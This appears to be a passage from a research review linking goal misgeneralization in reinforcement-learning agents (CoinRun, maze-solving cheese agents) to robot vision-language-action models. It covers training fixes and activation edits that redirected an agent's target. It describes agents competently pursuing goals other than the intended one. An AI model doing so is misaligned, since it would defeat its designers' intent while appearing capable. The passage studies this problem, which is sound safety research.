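A trained agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal even when it is given no instruction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in video games with agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behavior that earns reward. In CoinRun, the agent had to avoid obstacles and reach a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

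They call this *goal misgeneralization*. Their definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting and that pursuit of some goal explain its path better than an arbitrary policy does, so an agent that gets stuck does not qualify. LIBERO-CF's biased rate makes a similar distinction, because a robot that completes the training task instead of the requested one has kept its skills.

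Several goals can fit the same behavior. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right or heading for the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could pass through, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. Yet the agent's *critic*, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values just before the wall. The researchers could not have identified the behavior's goal from the critic alone. For the same reason, decoding an instruction from one part of a VLA does not establish what the robot is pursuing.

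More varied training helped in CoinRun too. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere at test time. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin by training further on altered levels without reward information.

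These results make it more plausible that breaking a correlation in the training data can change what an agent pursues. They do not show how much variety a VLA needs, and Hou and Zhao's few alternative tasks barely helped π0.5.

The comparison is closest when an experimenter moves an object, as with the butter and the coin. It is weaker for swapped instructions, because the CoinRun agent had only one rewarded task and no input for requesting another. These agents also learned from reward, whereas VLAs mainly learn by imitation.

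In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. The agent was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right region. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. The researchers could predict which it would do with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The agent's target thus depended partly on the situation, as it seems to in VLAs.

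The researchers found 11 groups of activations, called channels, that tracked the cheese's position. They then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value at another position. Without further training, this often made the agent go towards that position and ignore the real cheese, though it worked better for some positions than others. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

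This experiment shows that someone can change a target representation inside a trained network and the network can still navigate. It does not show that a VLA's instruction sets such a representation. The edit may have changed what the network perceived rather than what it pursued. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the activation pattern associated with cheese, the agent often behaved as if it could not see the cheese. An agent that still pursued cheese but perceived it in the wrong place would also go to the edited position.
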